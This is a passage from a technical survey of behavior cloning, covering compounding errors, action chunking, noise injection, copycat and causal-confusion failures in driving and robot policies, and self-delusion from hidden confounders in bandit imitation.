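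The situation is worse if the machine itself may be unstable. Another of their theorems gives a lower bound of order $\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations, even if its policy is random or abrupt, or uses the whole history. For a task of 100 steps, the proof needs a state with at least 43 dimensions.

How fast errors grow can depend on the form of the commands. Lazzati and colleagues prove a similar exponential lower bound for memoryless policies, but note that growth of order $T^2$ is possible instead when a robot moves almost exactly to each commanded position. The next state then depends mostly on the latest command, so little of any earlier deviation remains to be amplified.

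### Chunks when the machine is stable

In the example above, the machines were safe until the policy started reacting to deviations, which suggests letting the policy react less often. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that action chunking can keep errors from growing exponentially if the machine is open-loop stable.

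Commands are fixed during a chunk, so a deviation present at the start of the chunk fades. At the next observation, the policy's response may enlarge what remains. Suppose the response multiplies the deviation by 3, and the machine then shrinks it by 10 percent per step. Over a chunk of 10 steps, the combined factor is $3 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.05$, so the deviation still grows from chunk to chunk. With 11 steps, the factor is 0.94 and the deviation shrinks. If the response multiplies the deviation by 6 instead, the chunk needs 18 steps. If the response multiplies it by 3 but the machine shrinks it by only 1 percent per step, the chunk needs 110 steps.

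The theorem has the same form. Let $E_{\text{train}}$ be the expected sum of squared action errors on the demonstrations. Let $E_{\text{run}}$ be the expected sum of squared differences between the policy's and the expert's states and actions when both start from the same state, with each step capped at 1. If the number of actions executed per chunk exceeds

$$\frac{\log(\text{a polynomial in } L \text{ and } \kappa)}{\log(1/\gamma)},$$

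then $E_{\text{run}} \le c\,E_{\text{train}}$, where $c$ does not depend on the length of the task.

The theorem also requires each chunk to consist of the actions that some memoryless policy would take in a simulated system that the policy keeps stable. The simulation need not resemble the real machine. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments. They trained ordinary networks to predict several actions, so the gains they found do not follow directly from the theorem.

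The first experiment used a six-dimensional version of machine A, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all reached a training error of at most $10^{-6}$. Frequent feedback still led to error that grew exponentially in rollouts, and chunking reduced it.

Their next test was Tool Hang, a simulated task from the robomimic benchmark that requires a high-precision insertion. The expert was a trained, deterministic policy with access to the full state, so hidden information and human pauses could not explain any benefit from executing actions in chunks. From 100 successful demonstrations, they trained policies to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions, then varied how many the robot executed before observing again. They trained three models per setting and ran each 50 times. Executing a few more actions raised success sharply, while predicting more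 had a smaller effect. Success fell for the longest chunks, since executing 32 actions meant about 1.5 seconds without feedback. In a different set-up with human demonstrations, Lazzati and colleagues measured 28.0 percent success on Tool Hang with single actions and 75.2 percent with chunks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability of such tasks to how engineers control robot arms. The policy outputs a desired position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects small disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller. Chunking made its performance far worse, as one would expect if its deviations grow while the policy isn't observing them.

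### How often deviations really shrink

Even when an arm has a low-level controller, a deviation may carry into contact with an object, where it can behave differently. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal changed one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, then replayed the following actions unchanged. Goyal fitted a trend to the deviation over 24 steps and classed the state as stable if the trend showed it at least halving, unstable if at least doubling, and unresolved if the trend was weaker or uncertain.

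In the Tool Hang demonstrations, 1.4 percent of states were stable, 31.3 percent were unstable and the rest were unresolved. No task had more than 5.5 percent stable states. The unstable share in Tool Hang was higher over a window of only 8 steps, at 65.6 percent, because deviations tended to grow quickly at first and then level off.

An early rise is compatible with the definition of stability, since $\kappa$ allows for it. Leveling off is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because a constant deviation corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and the required chunk length goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If deviations also level off in Zhang and colleagues' version of Tool Hang, their theorem cannot fully explain why chunks helped there. Lazzati and colleagues propose instead that the benefit comes largely from acting on older observations.

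More frequent feedback did not solve the problem either. When Goyal repeated the test with policies that chose a new action at every step, only 3 to 88 states per task were confidently stable. Feedback often stopped a deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink. These policies had learned from demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so they had little chance to learn how to correct deviations.

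### Noise while the expert acts

Demonstrations can include corrections if something pushes the expert off the path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, even if the machine is unstable on its own. Zhang and colleagues give a practical way to get such data:

1. The expert performs some of the demonstrations normally.
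2. In the others, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the machine carries it out.
3. The computer records the command the expert chose, without the disturbance.
4. A learning algorithm fits a memoryless policy to both sets together.

The expert sees the result of each disturbance and responds, so the data now show what to do slightly off the path. In the two-machine example, a sideways push would immediately show whether the expert adds $-1.125y$ or $0.969y$.

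The guarantee requires that the machine, the expert and the learned policy be smooth and that the machine be stable under the expert's control. It need not be stable on its own. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the noise level $\sigma$ is below a limit set by the smoothness, then

$$E_{\text{run}} \le c\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{train}},$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the mixed data. Growth is therefore at most linear in the length of the task. Noise does not need to explore every direction equally. The directions in which the machine amplifies disturbances most are also those in which the noise moves it farthest, so the data contain the most information about corrections where errors are most dangerous.

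The undisturbed demonstrations are necessary because noise can keep the expert off the path it would otherwise follow. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the expert always returns to zero in one step. When the state has many dimensions, random disturbances almost never cancel out, so nearly all the noisy states lie some distance from zero. A policy could match the expert at all of those states and still be wrong at zero, where the expert stays when undisturbed.

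The experiments used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, in runs of 300 steps. For each setting, five policies were trained and evaluated over 100 runs. Noise levels on HalfCheetah ranged from 0 to 1.0, where 1.0 changes each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Sufficiently large noise improved performance to about the level of DAgger and of DART, a method that repeatedly adapts the noise to the learned policy's errors. Both of those methods collected their data in five rounds, while noise injection needed one. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than either. Recording the disturbed commands as the correct answers, by contrast, was catastrophic on HalfCheetah.

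Noise also helped on Tool Hang, where half of the 50 demonstrations were disturbed at a level of 0.05. It is less suited to long chunks, because a policy that predicts a whole chunk from one observation cannot predict which disturbances will occur during it, so the expert's later corrections look random. Zhang and colleagues also caution that noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks. For example, disturbing a person's hand as they spoon sugar could make them spill it.

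### Full states and no memory

Both of Zhang and colleagues' theorems assume that the expert acts on the current state alone and that the policy observes this state exactly, so they don't cover a robot that counts spoonfuls from its history. That history could also help the robot correct deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that multiplies its deviation by a number whose magnitude is greater than 1 but whose sign is unknown, such as 1.1 or −1.1. Any smooth memoryless response makes the deviation grow for at least one of the two signs. A policy that remembers one step can compare the deviation before and after its last command, work out the sign, and cancel the deviation with its next command.

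However, Simchowitz and colleagues wrote this policy by hand. If the deviation is zero in every demonstration, nothing in the data would lead behavior cloning to learn this policy. Adding noise during the demonstrations would put deviations and corrections into the recorded histories too, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that take histories as input.

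## Driving policies that copy their last action

Extra input can make a cloned policy worse even when the input is accurate and relevant. Researchers found this problem early in work on self-driving cars. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a policy trained at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a view of the road from above, including a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. When a person stops at a stop sign, the trail shows the car slowing down in nearly every frame of the stop, so a network can predict most of these frames by extending the trail, without using the stop sign. In closed loop, the trail comes from the policy's own driving and shows no slowing until the policy brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the trail shows slowing never stops.

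To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues removed the trail from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. The network then had to predict the stop from other inputs, such as the sign. In 20 simulated scenarios, their final policy behaved correctly both with the stop sign and without it. But every version they tested used this dropout of past motion, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

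Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training the same network with and without the car's past positions. The policy with history had a lower error on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.83, against 0.99 without it), but it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints these results.

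### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues explain such results with two imaginary driving policies. Policy A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, while policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, the light is on in nearly every frame where the expert brakes, and policy A learns to brake when the light is on. When policy A is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Policy B drives better despite having less information, because it can't rely on the light.

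This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. The brake light and the current action are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. Setting the light by hand would reveal this, because the expert's braking would not change. In the notation of causal inference, a policy should match $p(a_t \mid do(o_t))$, the expert's response when someone sets the observation, and not just $p(a_t \mid o_t)$, the pattern in the recordings. A policy that uses only the true causes stays correct when its own actions change how often the light is on.

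To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar (a car must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. In closed loop, the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the validation loss and the game score.

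Their remedy is to find out which inputs matter by trying policies that ignore some of them. With $n$ input variables there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so training a separate policy for each is impractical. They instead trained one network with a random subset of its inputs set to zero in each example, and added an input that marked which ones were missing. The same network can then act as any of the $2^n$ policies. They ran it on the task with different subsets and used linear regression to estimate how much each input raised or lowered the total reward. In later trials, they favored subsets with higher predicted reward. In an alternative version, they asked the expert to label the states on which the candidate policies disagreed most.

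In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. The version that used expert labels also needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. For the Atari games, a second network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then raised performance in Pong and UpNDown to the level of policies without the extra number, but expert labels did not help.

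The method needs separate variables that it can switch off. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, so that each contained part of the previous action, the reward after 20 expert queries was −165 instead of −140. Camera images also mix information this way. The more successful version also needs practice runs and a reward, and engineers often use imitation learning to avoid these.

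### The car that never starts

The same problem can occur without any past frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA. Each policy received one camera image and the car's current speed, which it needed to learn when to accelerate or brake. But a speed of zero also indicates that the car was stationary a moment ago, and in the training recordings a stationary car nearly always stays stationary. Some of the policies stopped at a red light and never drove off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

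Suppose stops last five seconds on average and the camera records ten frames a second. In an average stop of 50 frames, the expert stays stopped in 49 and drives off in one. A policy that always repeats the last action is right in 98 percent of the stopped frames, but in closed loop it never starts moving again. A policy that reacted to the green light 0.2 seconds faster than the expert would drive almost normally, yet it would be wrong in two frames out of 50 and score only 96 percent. A faster camera raises the copying policy's score. At 50 frames a second, an average stop has 250 frames, and copying is right in 99.6 percent of them.

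The result is similar under the logarithmic loss. Suppose the car is stopped half the time and that moving is as persistent as stopping. A policy with no information gives each action a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per frame. A policy that knows only the last action can reduce the loss to 0.098. Even if the traffic light predicts every change perfectly, learning to use it can remove only the remaining 0.098, so copying already achieves 86 percent of the possible improvement. Sampling actions from the learned probabilities would not fix the policy either, because the car would drive off after five seconds on average, whatever the color of the light.

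Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program that had access to the simulator's internal state. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data, and in most scenarios the best policies were trained on only 10 hours. They attribute this to a lack of variety, because all the data came from one small town and extra hours mostly added more examples of the most common situations. The results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

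The paper's partial remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as a second task. This encourages the network to extract visual cues related to speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, and depend less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Even with this change, some cars failed to restart after stopping.

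### The copycat problem

The brake light, the trail of dots and the speed reading all reveal the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focused on this form of causal confusion, which they call the copycat problem, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its observation history. Two camera frames are often enough to show whether a car was braking.

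Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, including Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The policies received joint positions but no velocities, so a single observation was not enough to act well. With two observations, a policy could estimate velocity, but it could also infer the last action. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's, and in Hopper its error was about eight times smaller. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move. Across tasks, policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward.

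A clone's actions may be predictable because it averages out random variation in the expert's actions, so predictability doesn't prove copying. A stronger test is to change what the policy can learn about its last action. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of features $e_t$, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, while the encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction fail.

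The adversary also receives the correct current action $a_t$. This is because the right action is usually the same as the last one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the current one. While the car waits at a red light, the current action is to brake, and the adversary can guess from it that the car was braking before, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding this. When the car drives off, the current action suggests that it was already moving, and the adversary can improve on that guess only if the features reveal that the car was braking. The encoder thus learns to remove information about the previous action that the current action does not already contain. Formally, it maximizes the conditional entropy $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$, the uncertainty about the previous action given the features and the current action.

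The full method adds an information bottleneck, which puts noise on the features and penalizes the encoder for every bit it passes on. With $E$, $F$ and $D$ for the encoder, decoder and adversary, and $\ell$ for the squared error, the training objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),\,a_t)\big] + \lambda\,B(E) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(D(\mu_t,\,a_t),\,a_{t-1})\big],$$

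where $\mu_t$ is the features before the noise, $B(E)$ is the bottleneck penalty, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the two additions. The table gives the average reward over five training runs.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
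| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Reward more than tripled in Hopper and more than doubled in Walker2d. The policies also fit the demonstrations less closely. With the adversary alone, the error on held-out Hopper demonstrations was about ten times that of plain cloning, but the reward was 683, compared with 293 for plain cloning. In five of the six tasks, even plain cloning did better with two observations than with one. Copying therefore reduced the benefit of history in these tasks but seldom made history harmful, probably because a policy performs so poorly without velocities.

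The bottleneck alone raised the Walker2d score to 962, so part of the gain came from limiting what the encoder passes on, not from targeting the previous action. Expert labels could help more, as DAgger reached 2,170 in Walker2d with 1,000 queries, though only 701 with 100. Dropout of past observations, modeled on ChauffeurNet, did worse than plain cloning in five tasks and slightly better in Humanoid. Wen and colleagues suggest that dropout works best when the misleading information is in a single known input. Their own method did not significantly improve results with camera images, so its value for driving is uncertain.

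Later remedies also restrict how a policy uses its history. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), PrimeNet gives a policy that receives several frames the prediction of another policy that receives only one. Another method penalizes policies for retaining information about past actions. Lei, Liang and colleagues (2026) list both as attempted solutions in *VPWEM*, but still warn that simply giving a robot policy a longer history often makes the policy worse.

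### More data and larger models

Copying is a good approximation to the expert, but often not the best one. If the traffic light is visible, a policy that uses it can predict the expert's action in the frames where copying fails. With enough of those frames and a capable network, training should eventually favor using the light. This does not apply where even a perfectly fitted model goes wrong by treating its own actions as evidence about what the expert knew. De Haan and colleagues' tasks gave some early support for the idea that more data helps, since a few of the confused policies recovered with many more demonstrations. Codevilla and colleagues found the opposite with their repetitive data.

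Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested the idea directly. They began with a version of the brake-light example in which the input consists of an obstacle signal, a light showing whether the brake was on at the previous step, and three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. They measured what a network had learned by

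$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on}),$$

which is negative for a policy that responds more to the light and grows without limit as the policy learns the correct rule. Deeper networks learned the rule faster. A linear network made no progress, although the rule is simple enough for a linear network to represent.

They then trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play dozens of video games from the screen image. The full dataset had more than 8,300 hours of human play. Each policy received the past 200 time steps, or ten seconds, including past key presses and mouse movements. Leaving out the past actions would have made the policies less likely to copy them, but including them made the play look more human, because the policies held an action for several frames before switching. The policies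 copied heavily when the dataset was small and the network lacked a separate module for turning its output into key presses.

To measure how much policies rely on past actions, Yue and colleagues replaced about half of the frames in recordings with frames from other scenes in the same game. They left the past actions unchanged and measured how much the predicted action probabilities shifted. If a policy only copied past actions, its predictions would not shift. The shift was generally larger for bigger models and bigger datasets, but with the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames, bigger models did not reliably show a larger shift.

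This is the clearest evidence that scale can weaken copying, but the measure is indirect, because a policy can react strongly to changed images without reacting correctly. The score also kept rising after models began to overfit, and at some points in training a 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million. Most importantly, the past actions in the test came from people, so the test does not show what happens when the policy's own mistakes fill the ten-second history.

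Their larger models generally did better in closed-loop play, but these results are weaker evidence about copying. In a simple racing game, the largest model finished a lap in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1. Human judges also noted faults, including standing idle, in 18 runs of DOOM and Quake per model. In total, they counted two idle spells for the smallest model, then eight, two and one in order of increasing size, which is too few to establish a trend. The training data included some human corrections of the policy's play, so these results don't test training on ordinary demonstrations alone. One large gap between recordings and live play came instead from video compression, which affected the training videos but not the live images.

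The large scaling studies in driving don't settle whether scaling up makes a policy copy its last action less, because an overall score can improve either way. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarizes their result as a roughly constant gain for each doubling of the data, both on recordings and in closed loop. They left out past history because it can predict the future too well, but they did supply the current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which still reveal much about the last action. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) likewise finds that closed-loop driving improves as the training loss falls.

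Researchers still find that current driving systems take this shortcut, usually by relying on ego status (the car's own speed and recent motion). *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can get competitive scores from ego status and route directions alone, and calls such shortcuts an open challenge. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a network in which one branch plans from the scene without ego status, and reports that this reduces reliance on the shortcut.

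Copying policies can score well on recordings partly because the recorded driving is often simple. In much of nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, continuing the current motion is nearly always right. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses more varied traffic, and there AD-MLP, a planner based on the car's own past states, had the largest error on recordings and also drove worst in closed loop. More varied recordings can therefore reveal a copying policy before it is tested in closed loop.

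Driving policies still need a closed-loop test. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driving system openpilot and tests it in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Training longer on human recordings gave the lowest prediction error in its group of variants, but it also added the most runs that failed through the policy's own fault. Copying may not be the cause, since a policy can also fail in places where no human drove. Whatever the cause, the failures did not show up in the prediction error.

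## Policies that take their own actions as evidence

More data and larger networks can weaken a policy's tendency to copy its last action, but a related failure can occur even when a policy fits unlimited demonstrations perfectly, if the expert knows a fact that the policy cannot observe. The expert's actions reveal this fact, so past actions in the demonstrations are evidence about it. In closed loop, the policy produces the past actions itself without observing the fact, but still treats them as evidence about it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

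Self-delusion differs from the copycat problem in that the confounding variable stays hidden from the policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that work on causal confusion, such as de Haan and colleagues', assumes that the policy's observations contain this variable or that the policy could observe it.

### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model has to choose, it can only pick at random. Yet once it has picked a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

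Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that follows. Someone watching the expert should condition on the action:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the expert would act this way if $\theta$ were true. A policy that chose the action without knowing $\theta$ should treat it as an intervention, written $do(a)$:

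$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The action still matters because the observation depends on it, but the choice of action is no longer evidence. Behavior cloning learns the version with the extra factor because that version best predicts the expert.

### Two arms

The same error can persist over many steps even when the policy gets feedback. Consider a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, one of which is right for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm is right and pulls it 90 percent of the time. Each pull gives feedback on whether the arm was right, but the feedback is correct only 60 percent of the time. The learner receives the full history of pulls and feedback.

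Suppose an episode begins with a pull that gets negative feedback. In 100 demonstrations, the expert first pulls the correct arm 90 times and gets negative feedback on 36 of those pulls. It pulls the wrong arm the other 10 times and gets negative feedback on 6. So the pulled arm is correct in 36 of the 42 demonstrations that begin with negative feedback, or 6/7. The learner's own first pull is random, so in 100 episodes it pulls the correct arm 50 times, with negative feedback on 20, and the wrong arm 50 times, with negative feedback on 30. The pulled arm is correct in only 20 of the 50 episodes that begin with negative feedback, or 2/5. A perfectly cloned policy still uses the 6/7 from the demonstrations.

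Expressed as odds, the pull multiplies the odds that its arm is right by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the negative feedback multiplies them by $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. The mistaken learner applies both factors and the correct one only the second. If the learner keeps pulling the same arm and keeps getting negative feedback, the two calculations diverge:

| Pulls, all with negative feedback | Odds for the arm, own pulls as evidence | Probability | Odds for the arm, own pulls as interventions | Probability |
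|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | 2 to 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 0.97 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 216 to 1 | 0.995 | 8 to 27 | 0.23 |

With each additional pull in its memory, the mistaken learner becomes more confident in an arm that has received only negative feedback. A longer memory of its own actions therefore hurts this learner, although it helps the correct one. Removing past actions from the input would not solve the problem, because feedback is of little use without a record of which arm it concerned.

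Both learners choose the next pull by sampling from the expert's behavior, averaged over the two possibilities. After the first negative feedback, the mistaken learner repeats its arm with probability 0.79, and the correct learner repeats its arm with probability 0.42. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call such repetition latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*.

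### When feedback is strong enough

Let $p$ be the chance that the expert pulls the right arm and $q$ the chance that the feedback is correct, with both above one half. One negative signal outweighs the learner's own pull only if $q/(1-q)$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, that is, only if the feedback is more reliable than the expert.

The same condition decides the long run. Suppose the learner is nearly certain of the wrong arm. It then pulls that arm in a fraction $p$ of steps, as an expert would if the arm were right. The logarithm of the odds for the wrong arm changes on average by

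$$(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; (2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

per step. The first term comes from the learner's own pulls and the second from the feedback. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the change is $1.76 - 0.08$, so the error reinforces itself. If the feedback is correct 95 percent of the time, the change is $1.76 - 2.65$, and the learner escapes. A learner that treats its pulls as interventions has only the second term, so it improves whenever the feedback carries information. At $q = 0.6$ this is slow, taking about 57 steps on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the wrong arm.

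Near $p = q$, a small change in either number reverses the sign of the average change, and over many steps even a slight average change decides the outcome. Swamy and colleagues found sharp phase transitions of this kind in a bandit with five arms. They varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback, ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting, and tested whether the learner made more mistakes than the expert. The on-policy learner, which treated its pulls as interventions, matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner, which treated its pulls as the expert's, matched the expert in some settings and latched in others. Where it latched, it kept its random first arm and was right in about one episode in five.

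With $K$ arms, the expert's mistakes are spread over $K-1$ wrong arms, so each pull is stronger evidence for its arm. The condition for escape becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > (K-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For five arms and an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the feedback must be correct more than 97 percent of the time. This threshold applies to learners that sample as the expert would, and the noise that Swamy and colleagues added to their learners' choices may shift it. A less accurate expert lowers the threshold, which agrees with their finding that cloning then worked for a wider range of feedback. They explain this by the density ratio, called $r$ in the discussion of Spencer and colleagues' regimes. A noisier expert's runs are more like those of a learner choosing at random.

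Ortega and colleagues' own bandit shows that with more than two arms, feedback can be more reliable than the expert and still not be reliable enough. Their expert pulls the right one of five arms 60 percent of the time, and the feedback is correct 75 percent of the time, but the formula requires about 86 percent. The paper prints three runs of 20 pulls for a learner that conditioned on its own pulls. In one, the learner chose arm 3 in all but one pull and got positive feedback five times, although arm 1 was right. In another it mostly repeated arm 2, and in the third it settled on arm 1. In all three runs where the learner treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and ended mostly on arm 1.

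### Unlimited demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues computed their bandit learners' policies exactly with Bayes' rule, so their results show what ideal cloning would do but not whether networks learn to do it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a recurrent network on Ortega and colleagues' bandit. The network trained on newly generated demonstrations at every update, about 500,000 episodes in all, so it could not overfit a small dataset. It closely matched the ideal conditional policy both on the expert's histories and in closed loop, and in closed loop it did much worse than the expert.

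Better coverage doesn't solve the problem either. In the two-arm example, a large enough dataset contains every short history the learner could produce, but the actions recorded after each history are right only if the expert made the earlier pulls. Guarantees that treat the history as the state don't apply, for the same reason. They assume that a given history and action produce the next observation with the same probability, whoever is acting. In this example, a first pull gets positive feedback 58 percent of the time if the expert makes it and 50 percent of the time if the learner does.

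### Letting the learner act during training

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, puts the learner's own guesses into the training histories:

1. The learner chooses an action, and the environment responds to that action.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, gives the action they would have taken.
3. The training loss uses the expert's action as the correct answer, but the history keeps the learner's.

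In the two-arm example, after a random first pull and negative feedback, the expert names the same arm in 42 percent of cases. The correct learner should use this probability, so ordinary supervised learning now gives the right answer. DAgger collects the same kind of labels to reduce distribution shift. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data and a better network can also reduce distribution shift, but not the bias from a hidden fact.

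Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$ be a policy's error late in a long run, measured on its own histories, and let $u$ again limit how much one mistake can worsen the outcome if the expert then takes over. If the history eventually reveals enough about the hidden fact, wrong guesses at the start average out, and the policy's average shortfall per step approaches at most $u\,\varepsilon_{\text{on}}$. Their bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from the entire run. They show that this bound can be tight, but their example has permanent mistakes and no hidden fact, so it does not involve self-delusion.

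In tests with HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, the expert knew a target speed, while the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five states and four actions lowered its reward, but DAgger's reward did not fall sharply with the same history. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the cloned policy had only 25 demonstrations, while DAgger collected 180 further runs with expert labels. Ordinary copying from too little data could explain part of the result.

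Vuorio and colleagues largely removed this doubt by again using unlimited demonstrations. Their tasks included a version of HalfCheetah and a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, though only the expert knew whether they were. Recurrent cloned policies did much worse than policies that were given the hidden information. DAgger quickly approached the informed policies' performance in all three tasks.

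### Without an expert on call

Recorded demonstrations cannot supply the labels for counterfactual teaching. If the learner pulls a different arm from the one in a recording, the rest of that recording no longer matches the learner's history. Switching to a recording that starts with the learner's arm doesn't help, because the right arm in that episode may be different.

Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's labels with practice runs, in which the learner acts in the environment without knowing the hidden fact, so its actions reveal nothing about it. A network trained on these runs learns to infer the fact from how the environment responds. It then estimates the fact in each demonstration, and a policy learns to copy the expert given this estimate. The method matched DAgger in two of the three simulated tasks and came close in the third. The method does not correct ordinary distribution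 shift, and it needs enough practice runs to learn how the environment responds.

Swamy and colleagues argue that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment, but Vuorio and colleagues prove an exception. Demonstrations alone can suffice if the hidden fact stays fixed and there are infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and covering every combination of state and action infinitely often. The learner can then infer separately from each recording how the environment responds and how the expert acts. The coverage condition holds for a noisy bandit expert who keeps trying every arm, but not for one who never pulls a wrong arm.

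### What a knowing expert does not demonstrate

An expert's labels don't teach the learner to gather information that the expert already has. Suppose the learner could use one step to run a reliable test of which arm is right. An expert who already knows would never recommend the test, so neither cloning nor DAgger would teach the learner to use it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) describe this in *To Distill or Decide?* as a well-documented failure of copying better-informed experts. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a simulated example. The teacher observes all eight cells around it and can walk straight to the goal without turning, while the student observes only the three cells ahead and must turn to avoid obstacles.

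Even with labels on its own histories, a student can at best match the teacher's behavior averaged over what the student cannot observe. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves this and shows that the remaining loss equals the information the teacher's action carries about what the student cannot observe. *PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case. A student must produce $T$ identical bits but starts by choosing each at random. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every step. The teacher would always succeed if it acted itself, but the student sees only the earlier bits, and given those, the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student therefore learns nothing, and with ten bits it succeeds in about one attempt in 500.

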